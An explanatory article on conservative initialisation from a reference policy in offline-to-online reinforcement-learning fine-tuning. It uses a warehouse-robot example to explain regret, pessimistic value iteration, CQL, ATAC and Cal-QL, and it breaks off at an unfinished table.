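# Conservative initialisation from a reference policy in online reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

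## What can go wrong when a trained agent keeps learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving numerical feedback. Designers now train many agents on recorded experience from an earlier system before letting them act and keep learning from the results. Performance often drops soon after this switch, sometimes far below its level when the agent started acting.

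One protection is conservative initialisation from a reference policy, which is a known way of acting, usually the one that produced the recorded data. Designers use this data to give the agent cautious estimates of what its actions are worth, then keep those estimates, or the agent's behaviour, close to the reference policy as the agent keeps learning. Whether the result counts as safe depends on whether the aim is to rule out a large total loss, a single terrible week, or an injury to a bystander.

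### A robot that starts from another controller's logs

Suppose a warehouse robot carries crates from the shelves to a packing station. Engineers wrote a controller for it years ago, and the warehouse has kept the logs. The robot's state at each moment consists of its position, its battery level, whether it is carrying a crate, and what its sensors detect nearby. It takes an action, such as turning into an aisle or waiting, then receives a number called a reward and enters a new state. The reward is 1 for delivering a crate, minus 0.01 for every second of the trip. An episode is one complete run of the task, here a single trip. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state.

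The value of a policy in a state is the total reward expected from there to the end of the episode. The Q-function gives the expected total for taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) defines both as plain sums over an episode of fixed length. Other papers, including *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023), use much the same idea but shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step.

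The robot is now at a junction, carrying a crate. The long aisle takes 20 seconds, so its Q-value is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The narrow aisle takes 10 seconds when it is clear, which gives a value of 0.90. When a pallet blocks it, the robot has to back out and go round, so the trip takes 50 seconds and the value falls to 0.50. The narrow aisle is the better choice if it is clear more than three times in four. But the old controller never used the narrow aisle, so the logs contain no data on how often pallets block it, and the only way to find out is to send the robot down it.

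Learning requires trying actions whose results are unknown, which is awkward outside a simulator. Bista (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, and that a network controller cannot deliberately overload a live network to see what happens.

An agent estimates its true Q-values, usually with a neural network, and improves the estimates by comparing them with one another. Suppose the robot is one second from the junction and estimates the value of driving on at 0.85. Driving on gives a reward of −0.01 and leads to the junction, where the estimated value is 0.80, for a total of 0.79. The gap of 0.06 is the Bellman error, and training reduces it by moving the 0.85 towards 0.79. For the true Q-function, the gap is zero on average. But training corrects only the estimates for steps that appear in the data. If the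 estimate for the narrow aisle is far too high, at 0.99, the logs can't correct it because they contain no steps into that aisle.

Coverage is how well the data include the states and actions that a policy would visit. Pessimism means lowering the estimates where coverage is thin, so that the robot does not head down the narrow aisle based on a guess.

### From the logs to the warehouse floor

The logs are the offline data. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. Training on the logs alone is offline reinforcement learning. In online fine-tuning, which comes next, the robot drives its own trips and keeps learning from them. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the procedure as an offline algorithm producing a starting policy, which an online algorithm turns into a final policy after N rounds of interaction.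 The goal is to make the final policy as good as possible.

An agent that ends up with a good policy can still perform badly while it is learning, which matters if it is doing real work at the time. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) measures the starting success rate, the early drop and the final success rate separately. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot arm operates a microwave, a kettle, a light switch and a cabinet. An agent trained with WSRL, a method that collects some experience with the frozen starting policy before updating anything, began online learning with a success rate of 0.73. Within the first 100,000 steps, its success rate fell by 0.68, to about 0.05, but by 400,000 steps it had reached 0.93. An agent trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which holds down Q-values for actions outside the data, began at 0.70, fell to zero and finished at 0.44.

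Both WSRL and CQL were close to useless for a while early in online training. By the end, WSRL did very well, but CQL had lost more than a third of its initial performance. These results are averages over five runs, and in every run the agents lost access to the offline data once they went online. In a separate comparison, Cho and colleagues found that removing the offline data often caused the sharp early drop.

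The early drop in performance is often temporary. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses 24 fine-tuning runs on two simulated robots, one running and one hopping. Half of the runs returned to their starting level within about 12,000 steps, and the slowest took 38,000. The paper still recommends safeguards for real use, such as keeping the offline policy as a fallback. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), a learning curve for the hopping robot falls steeply at first, then recovers and ends above its starting point after a million steps. Nakamoto and colleagues call this initial loss of what the agent learned offline "unlearning".

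### The reference policy and the comparator policy

In the warehouse, the engineers' controller is the reference policy, the term Xie and colleagues use. Work on offline learning mostly calls it the "behaviour policy", because the data record its behaviour. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, call it the "logging policy", and use "baseline policy" for a policy that a new one should at least match. Another name is "prior policy".

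The different names sometimes go with different set-ups. In the work of Xie and colleagues, the learner can run the reference policy at any time and look up the probability of each of its actions. The learner that Sentenac and colleagues study gets only the recorded rewards. In the warehouse, the first learner would still have the old controller's software, while the second would have only its logs and could not fall back on the controller. Cho and colleagues tie their agent to another policy, the one produced by offline training, which may behave quite differently from whatever produced the data.

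The comparator policy is the policy against which the agent is measured in a guarantee. It can be the best possible policy, the reference policy, or anything in between, and the choice can determine whether the same results count as a loss or a gain. Suppose a trip is worth 0.80 on average under a robot's old controller, which is the reference policy, and 0.90 under the best possible policy. If the learning robot averages 0.82 over its first thousand trips, it falls short of the best policy by 80 in total but is 20 ahead of the old controller.

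Sentenac and colleagues define both totals for a simple setting with one decision per round. The two always differ by the number of rounds times the gap between the best policy and the logging policy, here 1,000 × 0.10 = 100. A robot that always copied the old controller would have no shortfall against the logging policy, so its shortfall against the best policy would grow by 100 every thousand trips. The comparison with the logging policy is also useful because that policy is often the one currently in service, as Sentenac and colleagues note, and whoever runs the system will not want a replacement that does worse.

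### Two learning curves with the same total

Theorists usually add up the agent's shortfall over all its episodes. The result is the cumulative suboptimality, or regret:

Regret after K episodes = the sum, for k = 1 to K, of [V(comparator) − V(agent in episode k)]

V(agent in episode k) is the value, at the start of the episode, of the policy the agent is then following. Nakamoto and colleagues use the optimal policy as comparator when they state the goal of fine-tuning, and so does *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* (2025). The latter also gives the standard aim, which is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, K, so that the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret equals the square root of K, it is 100 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.01 per episode.

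A small average shortfall can hide serious failures. If the comparator earns 1.0 in every episode, an agent that matches it in 9,900 episodes and fails completely in 100 has an average shortfall of only 0.01. For a smaller example on the same scale, suppose two robots each learn for a hundred episodes.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in each of episodes 1 to 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Shortfall in each of episodes 11 to 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
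| Regret after 100 episodes | 10 | 10 |
| Value in the worst episode | 0.9 | 0 |
| Episodes with a value below 0.8 | 0 | 10 |

Two robots can have the same regret even if robot A is slightly worse than the comparator in every episode, while robot B achieves nothing for ten episodes and then matches the comparator. B may well be the better choice in a warehouse, since it has finished learning and A has not, but few people would choose it if each episode were a patient. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) raise this objection to regret in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, noting that a few severe complications from a drug treatment can add up to the same regret as many minor side effects.

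They also prove that an algorithm can have the best possible regret bound and still make serious mistakes infinitely often. Many such algorithms add a bonus to actions they have rarely tried, and the bonus grows slowly with each episode. Eventually it outweighs any bad experience, and the algorithm tries the action again. A robot using such an algorithm would keep going back to a hopeless aisle for as long as it ran, but at longer and longer intervals, so the visits would barely affect its average performance.

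They propose counting bad episodes at every level of badness. If an episode counts as bad when its shortfall exceeds 0.5, Robot A has no bad episodes and Robot B has ten. At a threshold of 0.05, A has a hundred and B still has ten. A "uniform-PAC" guarantee (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") caps the count for all thresholds at once, with high probability, which also implies a bound on regret. Unlike regret, it distinguishes the two robots. But the cap need not be zero, so the guarantee can still allow disasters.

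The sum can also conceal early losses and rare failures. When the comparator is the reference policy, the terms can be negative, so later gains offset earlier losses. For example, ten episodes at 1.0 below the old controller and a hundred at 0.1 above it sum to zero. Each term is also an expectation, so a shortfall of 0.1 may mean that every crate arrives ten seconds late or that one crate in ten never arrives.

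### Three demands

For an agent, learning safely can mean keeping its total shortfall small, performing acceptably at every stage, or avoiding harm that the reward does not measure.

Keeping the total loss from mistakes small is a sensible goal when each mistake does little harm and the agent will run for a long time. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives two cases where this is the wrong goal. A clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm learns, and a self-driving car has to work from the start.

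Those cases need acceptable performance at every stage, which a regret bound does not guarantee. If the bound is 10 and the worst possible shortfall in an episode is 1.0, the agent can fail completely in ten episodes, at any time, and still satisfy the bound. A performance floor does not guarantee low regret either. If the comparator's value is 1.0 per episode, a robot that never drops below 0.8 satisfies a floor at that level but may lose 0.2 in every episode, for a total regret of 200 after a thousand episodes.

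To prevent damage, a floor on performance also requires someone to know in advance how the next episode is likely to go. *Policy Certificates* (2018) addresses the sharp drops in performance that are common during learning, for instance when an agent starts on a part of the environment it has not seen before. Before each episode, its algorithms give a range for the expected reward and a limit on how far that reward could be from the best possible. A doctor or an engineer can step in if the figures look poor, though the figures cover only expected reward.

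These checks all miss harm that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose the engineers made the old controller slow down near people. The logs include the slow stretches, but the robot's reward counts only crates and seconds, so slowing down registers only as lost time. A robot that learns to brush past workers at full speed will score higher than the old controller. It will have a negative shortfall against the reference policy and stay above the performance floor on every trip, but sooner or later it will hit somebody. Bista describes a similar case with drones that serve as flying phone masts. If the designer gives the safety penalties too little weight in the reward, the highest-scoring policy may break the safety limits.

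Low reward need not mean harm. A robot that stops in an empty aisle earns no reward but hurts nobody. Cho and colleagues warn that an early collapse in medicine or robotics can lead to harmful decisions, which is plausible, but they measured task success and did not test their method under hard safety constraints. When the simulated arm's success rate fell to zero, it had stopped completing its tasks, but that does not show whether it would have broken the kettle. To find out, someone would have to decide beforehand what harm to measure, record it separately from reward as a safety cost, and set a limit on it.

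## How can fixed data yield estimates that err on the safe side?

Suppose the warehouse has three packing stations, A, B and C, and the robot chooses one for each delivery. The logs record a reward between 0 and 1 for every past delivery. The old controller went to A 900 times with an average reward of 0.60, to B 90 times with an average of 0.55, and to C 10 times with an average of 0.80. The robot has to choose a station using only these logs.

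C has the best average, but it comes from only ten deliveries. If every reward were either 0 or 1 and C's true average were only 0.55, ten deliveries would still average 0.80 or more about one time in ten. With twenty such stations, the chance that at least one would average that much is almost nine in ten. So an agent that goes by the highest average tends to choose whichever station has been luckiest. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this "spurious correlation". Each average may be unbiased, but the agent uses the same data to estimate the rewards and to choose between them, so the average it chooses is usually too high.

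### Lower and upper confidence bounds

A confidence bound allows for this luck by adding a margin to each average or subtracting one from it. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin, or width:

width = √( log(K/δ) / (2m) )

Here K is the number of actions, m is how often the action appears in the data, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With K = 3 and δ = 0.01, the results for the stations are as follows.

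| Station | Deliveries | Average | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| B | 90 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| C | 10 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 1.33 |

With probability at least 0.99, all three true averages lie above their lower bounds. The probability that all three lie below their upper bounds is also at least 0.99. C's upper bound exceeds the maximum possible reward, so it can be replaced with 1.

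A pessimist chooses A, which has the highest lower bound, while an optimist chooses C, which has the highest upper bound. Optimism makes sense for an agent that can act, because a few more deliveries to C will show whether the station is any good and lower its upper bound if it isn't. An agent that has only the logs never gets that correction. Jin and colleagues point out that their pessimistic penalty is the usual optimistic exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

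Pessimism can make the robot pass up a better option. If C really is worth 0.80 and A 0.60, the robot gives up 0.20 on every delivery by staying with A. It would have chosen C if the logs had contained 44 deliveries there with the same average. But the loss is limited to 0.46 per delivery, because A is worth at least 0.54 and C at most 1.

Stations with little data are also unlikely to mislead the pessimist. If we add twenty more stations with ten deliveries each, and one of them has a perfect average of 1.0, its lower bound is only 0.38. A's lower bound falls from 0.54 to 0.53 because K is now 23, so the robot still goes to A.

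### Pessimistic value iteration

Most tasks involve a sequence of decisions, and then an overestimate can spread. If the agent thinks too well of one state, it will also think too well of every action that leads there. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, subtracts a penalty at every step to prevent this. It starts at the last step, H, and works backwards. At step h it computes, for each state s and action a,

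Q̂ₕ(s, a) = [estimated reward + estimated value of the next state] − Γₕ(s, a)

The part in brackets is the usual backup, computed from the pessimistic values already found for step h + 1, and Γ is the penalty. The algorithm clips the result to the range of possible totals, takes the best action in each state, and moves back a step.

The penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the brackets for all states, actions and steps at once, with high probability. When the states and actions are few enough to count, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism (2021)* uses a penalty of C·H·log(HSA/δ)/√n, where C is a constant and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The number of times the state-action pair appears in the data at that step is n, and the penalty halves when n quadruples.

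For example, suppose the robot turns left or right at a door and then unloads in the room it reaches. Only unloading earns a reward, which averages 0.70 in the left room and 0.95 in the right room in the logs. The penalty is 0.05 for each step on the left and 0.40 for each step on the right, where the old controller seldom went. The pessimistic values of the rooms are therefore 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 and 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. One step earlier, turning left is worth 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 and turning right is worth 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. The robot turns left, but it would have turned right without the penalties.

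### The comparator guarantee

How much can this caution cost? Let T(s, a) be the true counterpart of the bracket: the expected reward plus the expected pessimistic value of the next state. If the penalty covers the estimation error, the bracket lies within Γ of T on either side. Subtracting Γ then gives

T(s, a) − 2Γ(s, a) ≤ Q̂(s, a) ≤ T(s, a)

Clipping leaves both inequalities intact. The guarantee follows in three steps.

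1. Follow the agent's own path. By the right-hand inequality, its estimate at each step is at most the true expected reward plus its estimate at the next step. Adding these up to the end of the episode shows that the agent's starting estimate is no higher than its true value.
2. Follow the comparator's path instead. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q̂, so its estimate in any state is at least the Q̂ of the comparator's action. By the left-hand inequality, that is at least T − 2Γ. Adding up again, the agent's starting estimate is at least the comparator's true value minus twice the penalties along the comparator's path.
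3. Put the two together:

V(comparator) − V(agent) ≤ 2 × the sum, for h = 1 to H, of the expected Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) on the comparator's path

Jin and colleagues state this with the optimal policy as comparator, but the argument doesn't require optimality, so any policy can serve as the comparator, including the reference policy.

In the two-room example, the robot's shortfall against a policy that turns left is at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.20. Against a policy that turns right, the bound is 1.60, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 1. The packing-station example involves a single decision, so the widths serve as the penalties. The old controller's expected width is 0.9 × 0.056 + 0.09 × 0.178 + 0.01 × 0.534, or about 0.07. With probability at least 0.98, the pessimistic policy therefore earns at most about 0.14 less per delivery than the old controller, which is twice this width.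 The probability is at least 0.98 because the result requires both the upper and the lower bounds to hold.

The agent's own path doesn't appear in the bound. The agent may take actions with thin data, but only if they look good even after the penalty, in which case they are at least as good as the penalised estimate. Underestimating an action does no harm unless the comparator uses it. The data can therefore contain many gaps and bad decisions, provided that they cover what the comparator does. Jin and colleagues call this an "oracle property", because the agent does about as well as if someone had told it which path mattered. It also explains how an agent can beat the policy that produced its data, since the logs still contain the old controller's good trips even if most of its trips were wasted.

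Pessimism cannot make up for good trips that are missing from the logs. Steier calls the coverage that an offline agent inherits its "binding constraint", and theorists often measure that coverage with a single number, the concentrability coefficient.

When there are too many states to count, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features of each state and action. The penalty becomes c·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the list of features, Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the data plus the identity matrix, and c is a scaling factor. The penalty is large for combinations of features that are rare in the data. If the data cover the optimal policy well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is a problem and a dataset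 on which its expected shortfall is at least a fixed fraction of the same sum of penalties without the factor c. Since c grows with d and H, some room for improvement remains.

### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network has no visit counts, and its features change as it trains, so a reliable Γ is hard to come by. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods based on uncertainty estimates had generally not performed well offline, because the estimates have to be so accurate. CQL does without them and builds the caution into the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

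loss = α × (average Q of the learned policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared Bellman error

The loss adds a conservative term, with a weight α that the designer chooses, to the ordinary squared Bellman error. This term contains two averages of Q over states in the data. The first pushes down the Q-values of actions that the learned policy favours, which are often overestimates. The second is subtracted, so it pushes up the Q-values of recorded actions. The two effects cancel for an action that the learned policy and the reference policy take equally often.

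With a separate table entry for each state and action, Kumar and colleagues work out the exact result of an update:

new Q(s, a) = target − α × ( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) − 1 )

The target is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, π(a|s) is the probability that the learned policy takes action a in state s, and π_ref(a|s) is the same probability for the reference policy. At the packing stations there is no next state, so the target is the average reward. Suppose the learned policy often chooses C, and α is 0.01.

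| Station | Reference policy's share | Learned policy's share | Average reward | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.609 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.549 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.010 |

C's value collapses because the learned policy chooses it 80 times as often as the old controller did. In the next round, the policy will choose C less often, and the downward push will shift to the actions it chooses instead. In most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues replace the first average with a soft maximum, log Σ exp Q(s, a), which pushes the highest Q-values down most. This version adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

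A's value has gone up, from 0.60 to 0.609. If 0.60 is A's true average, CQL now overestimates it. So a "conservative" Q-function can be too high for individual actions, particularly those the reference policy often took. The lower-bound theorem concerns the value of the learned policy, which averages Q over that policy's choices. In the example this average falls by 0.63. The theorem has the form

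estimated value ≤ true value − α × (distance from the reference policy) + sampling error

In each state, the distance between the two policies is the sum of (π − π_ref)²/π_ref over actions. These distances are then added up over the states that the learned policy goes on to visit. The distance is zero only if the two policies agree. If α is large enough for the middle term to outweigh the sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound with high probability. With more data, a smaller α is enough. But as the learned policy approaches the reference policy, the distance shrinks towards zero and the necessary α grows without limit.

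Kumar and colleagues also prove a version of this for an agent whose policy changes slowly during training. They show that, with high probability, the final policy is worse than the reference policy by at most ζ. ζ is the sampling error minus the improvement that the agent achieves on the recorded data, so it can be positive when data are scarce.

These theorems hold for Q-functions stored as tables and, with further conditions, for Q-functions that are linear in fixed features. The extension to neural networks relies on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model during training. It also assumes one small gradient step at a time, and the lower bound holds on average over the states in the data, so the estimate may be too high in some of them. The theorem does not cover the networks people train in practice, and Kumar and colleagues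 leave a rigorous analysis of those to future work.

They did check some real networks, though. On three datasets from a simulated hopping robot, they compared each method's predicted value for its own policy with the return the policy actually earned. A negative number in this table means the method underestimated its policy's return.

| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
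|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the upward push | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| Lowest of 20 Q-networks | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
| BEAR | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |

BEAR keeps the learned policy close to the reference policy but does not lower the Q-values. Taking the lowest of several networks' estimates, a common remedy for overestimation, still gave values that were far too high, even with twenty networks. CQL's estimates were on the safe side every time, and the upward push kept them from being far too low. These results are encouraging, but they are averages from three datasets on one robot, and a network with a safe average could still have some dangerously high values.

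CQL performed well despite its cautious value estimates. On data that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5 with the hopping robot, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, while the best of the other methods scored 11.1. On data from a single policy, it usually did about as well as the best alternative. However, its low value estimates can hinder the agent once it starts learning online.

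### Pessimism relative to the reference policy

None of these guarantees rules out a policy slightly worse than the reference policy, and too much caution can make that more likely. Suppose the robot can reach the upper floor by a lift or a ramp. In 100 logged trips, the old controller took the lift 30 times, for an average reward of 0.90, and the ramp 70 times, for an average of 0.60, so its overall average was 0.69. Assume these averages are exactly right, though the robot cannot verify this.

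With the same width formula as before, the lower bounds are 0.60 for the lift and 0.41 for the ramp, so the pessimistic policy takes the lift and earns 0.90. If we triple the widths to be more cautious, the lower bounds drop to 0.01 and 0.02. The policy then always takes the ramp and earns 0.60, which is less than the controller it was meant to improve on.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by being pessimistic about a policy's advantage over the reference policy instead of its value. Their method, ATAC, is a game between an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is an estimated Q-function f. The actor's score is

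score(π, f) = average over the data of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

Here a is the action in the data, and f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions that π might take in the same state. For each policy, the critic is trained to minimise the score plus β times the squared Bellman error. This favours a Q-function that fits the data and rates the policy as low as possible relative to the reference policy. The actor then chooses the policy with the highest score under that policy's worst-case critic. A smaller β lets the critic fit the data less closely, which makes it more pessimistic.

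A short proof shows that this policy is no worse than the reference policy. One of the available critics is the policy's true Q-function, which has zero Bellman error. By a standard identity, the score under that critic equals the policy's true advantage over the reference policy, times a constant. The worst critic can only give a lower score, so the score never overestimates the advantage. If the actor copies the reference policy, the two terms in the score cancel on average under every critic, and the score is exactly zero. Since the actor can always copy the reference policy, the policy it chooses scores at least zero, and so its true advantage is at least zero too.

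β plays no part in this argument, which is why the guarantee holds for every β from zero upwards. In the example with the lift, solving the game gives a policy that takes the lift with probability 0.30 + 0.063β, until this reaches 1 at a β of about 11. At β = 0 the robot copies the old controller and earns 0.69. At β = 5 it earns 0.78, and from about 11 it earns 0.90. A badly chosen β can waste an opportunity, but it can't push the robot below 0.69. If the critic judged the policy's value on its own, then at β = 0 it could set every Q-value to zero. All policies would tie, and nothing would stop the robot from choosing the ramp.

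Cheng and colleagues trained agents over a range of β and compared them with the reference policy. In the clearest case, ATAC did better than the reference policy for every β from 0.01 to 10, while pessimism about the policy's own value worked only for a narrow range of β. They suggest starting at β = 0 and raising it gradually while testing the agent in the real world, which should keep performance above the reference policy's throughout.

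The proof assumes unlimited data from the reference policy, a critic flexible enough to represent the true Q-function, a set of policies that includes the reference policy, and an exact solution to the game. With finite data and neural networks, these assumptions hold only approximately, so the guarantee allows a small loss of uncertain size instead of zero. Like regret, the guarantee covers only averages, not single episodes.

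### When the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount

The nervous engineer's mistake was to subtract unequal amounts. If the engineer had subtracted 0.5 from both averages, the lift would still have come out ahead. Similarly, *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that when agents face situations missing from their training, their success depends much more on whether the pessimism respects the symmetries of the task than on the amount of pessimism.

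Weltevrede and colleagues used a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow, which has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. During training, the shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, a quarter turn apart. During testing, it can sit anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't affect the task, so the correct Q-values are the same at every angle. The researchers trained networks to reproduce two sets of deliberately lowered Q-values. One set was lowered in the same way at all four training positions, and the other was lowered in a way that broke the symmetry. The table gives the average test return over 50 runs, where the maximum is about 1.

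| Largest underestimate | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Values that were too low by ten times the maximum return did no harm if they were too low in the same way everywhere. An asymmetric underestimate of 0.1 was worse than a symmetric one a hundred times larger. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, symmetric pessimism of any size can generalise perfectly, with high probability, if the gap between the best action and the rest is wide enough. They also prove that, for these networks, there are tasks where a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric Q-function is certain to fail in testing, even though a far more pessimistic symmetric one succeeds.

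In offline learning, the data determine which estimates are pessimistic. If the warehouse has two identical aisles and the old controller always turned left, a pessimistic robot will give the right-hand aisle a lower value only because the controller never turned right. More data from the same controller would not help.

One remedy is to build the symmetry into training. Weltevrede and colleagues trained arms on data from a single shoulder position, using implicit Q-learning, another cautious offline method. With data of mixed quality, the average test return was 0.34. Adding rotated copies of the data raised it to 0.68, and adding a loss term that made the policy give the same output for a scene and its rotated copy raised it to 0.96. The results with CQL were similar. However, the designer has to know the symmetry beforehand, and the experiments cover only one simple task.

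The arms also did no learning during the tests. An agent that only ranks its options is unaffected if its Q-values are all ten points too low, but one that keeps learning will start to compare them with the rewards it receives.

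## Why can a cautious agent get worse when it starts learning online?

Suppose the robot can take a crate to the packing station by several routes. The old controller switched between them with no clear pattern, and its trips were worth 0.50 on average. From the logs, the robot has learned to prefer the main corridor, which takes 20 seconds and is worth 0.80, to a detour through the yard, which takes 70 seconds and is worth 0.30. But CQL has pushed every estimate far down, so the robot's Q-values are only 0.10 for the corridor and 0.05 for the yard. The corridor still ranks higher, so the robot takes it and does well.

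When the robot starts learning online, it tries the yard on one trip and earns 0.30, and training raises the yard's Q-value to match. The corridor's Q-value is still only 0.10, so the robot switches to the yard and earns 0.50 less on every trip than it would in the corridor. Because the yard's reward matches its Q-value, the Bellman error there is zero and training doesn't change the estimate. The robot recovers only after it takes the corridor again, earns 0.80 and corrects that estimate too.

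If the robot had valued the corridor at 0.80 from the start, 0.30 would have been a poor result. Instead, it compared a corrected estimate with an uncorrected one. Nakamoto and colleagues argue that this mismatch of scale is why agents trained with CQL unlearn.

The mistake in this example is easy to avoid. If a robot with a table of Q-values drove through the corridor on its first online trip, it would immediately raise its estimate for the corridor to 0.80 and have no reason to try the yard. This is harder with a neural network, because an update for one action also shifts the estimates for others, and the policy changes while the Q-function is still adjusting. Nakamoto and colleagues describe false peaks in the Q-function over poor actions, which draw the policy away from good actions that the data cover.

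### The drop on a pick-and-place task

Nakamoto and colleagues draw their evidence from a task in which a robot arm has to pick up an object and put it in a container without being distracted by a second object. The agent works from camera images and receives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Each attempt lasts at most 40 steps. The researchers pretrained agents for 50,000 steps with several offline methods, then let them learn online for 100,000 steps.

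All the agents started online learning with a success rate of about 0.5. Those trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL) or AWAC, which both keep the policy near the recorded actions, improved slowly and finished at 0.81 and 0.73. The CQL agent got worse at first and needed a large part of its online experience to get back to where it had started. But it finished at 0.97, which was a good reason to keep CQL and try to remove the initial drop.

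Before online learning began, CQL's average Q-value was far below the true returns. It jumped when the new data arrived, and performance recovered while the Q-values were moving into the true range. Learning then continued normally.

The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because new data can cause a drop in other ways. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) had already attributed the problem to distribution shift, in which the agent's own experience contains states and actions unlike those in the logs. Value estimates for these unfamiliar states and actions can also be too high. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) pretrained agents with TD3-BC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, and then dropped the penalty online. Performance collapsed early on, which the paper attributes to a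 Q-function that was too optimistic about new states.

In *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Zhang (2023) trained a simulated hopping robot with CQL on medium-quality data, then froze the Q-function and updated only the policy, using data from a random policy. Performance still fell below its offline level. The frozen Q-values never moved towards the true scale, so performance probably fell because they ranked actions badly in unfamiliar states. When Yu and Zhang replaced the Q-function with one rebuilt to agree with the offline policy, performance declined much more slowly.

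Nakamoto and colleagues saw something similar with IQL. When they made its policy updates more aggressive to speed up learning, the policy often found actions with falsely high values and unlearned. So a wrong scale can't be the only cause of unlearning. Correcting the scale before online learning starts, and checking whether the drop goes away, would show how much the scale contributes.

### A floor under the estimates

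An exact correction would require the true Q-function, which nobody has. Nakamoto and colleagues ask for something weaker, which they call calibration. A Q-function is calibrated with respect to a reference policy if, for every state s in the data,

average of Q̂(s, a) over the learned policy's actions ≥ V_ref(s)

The left side is the agent's estimate of its own policy's value, and the right side is the true value of the reference policy. CQL aims to keep the left side below the learned policy's true value. An estimate that satisfies both conditions lies between the two true values:

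V_ref(s) ≤ estimated value of the learned policy ≤ true value of the learned policy

For the robot in the corridor, any estimate from 0.50 to 0.80 works. Suppose the estimate is 0.52. When the robot tries the yard and earns 0.30, the yard's Q-value rises to 0.30, which is still below the corridor's 0.52. The robot therefore keeps using the corridor, and the corridor's estimate climbs towards 0.80 with each trip.

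But suppose the robot tries a route past the loading dock before it has updated its estimate for the corridor. This route takes 45 seconds and is worth 0.55, more than the corridor's estimated 0.52, so the robot switches to it. Each trip is now worth 0.25 less than a trip through the corridor, though still slightly more than one under the old controller. The floor protects the robot only against falling below the reference policy, so the robot can still lose any improvement over that policy that it gained from offline training.

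Even this protection depends on accurate estimates for the new routes. If the yard is sometimes clear and a lucky trip through it earns 0.60, the robot may switch to that route despite the floor.

A better reference policy gives more protection. With a reference value of 0.75, the route past the dock could not have ranked highest either. The definition allows any reference policy, but the agent has to know that policy's value, and for most policies it doesn't. Nakamoto and colleagues therefore use the policy that produced the data, because the logs contain its results. Their regret theorem includes the gap between this policy and the best one.

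The two conditions can also conflict. If offline training produces a policy with a value of 0.45, worse than the old controller, an estimate of at least 0.50 is an overestimate. The floor makes sense only when the offline-trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy.

### The Cal-QL algorithm

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, enforces the floor by changing the conservative term of the CQL loss, which becomes

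average of max( Q(s, a), V_ref(s) ) over the learned policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions

While a Q-value is above the floor, the maximum is the Q-value itself, and the loss works as it does in CQL. Once it falls below the floor, the maximum is V_ref(s), which doesn't depend on Q. Lowering Q further no longer reduces this part of the loss, so the downward push stops. The upward push on recorded actions and the Bellman error still apply.

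In the packing-station example, the old controller averaged 0.598 per delivery, which is the floor. As before, it went to station C for 1% of its deliveries, while the learned policy goes there for 80%. With a separate table entry for each station and α = 0.05, minimising the two losses gives the following Q-values.

| Station | Learned policy's share | Average reward | Q-value with CQL | Q-value with Cal-QL |
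|---|---|---|---|---|
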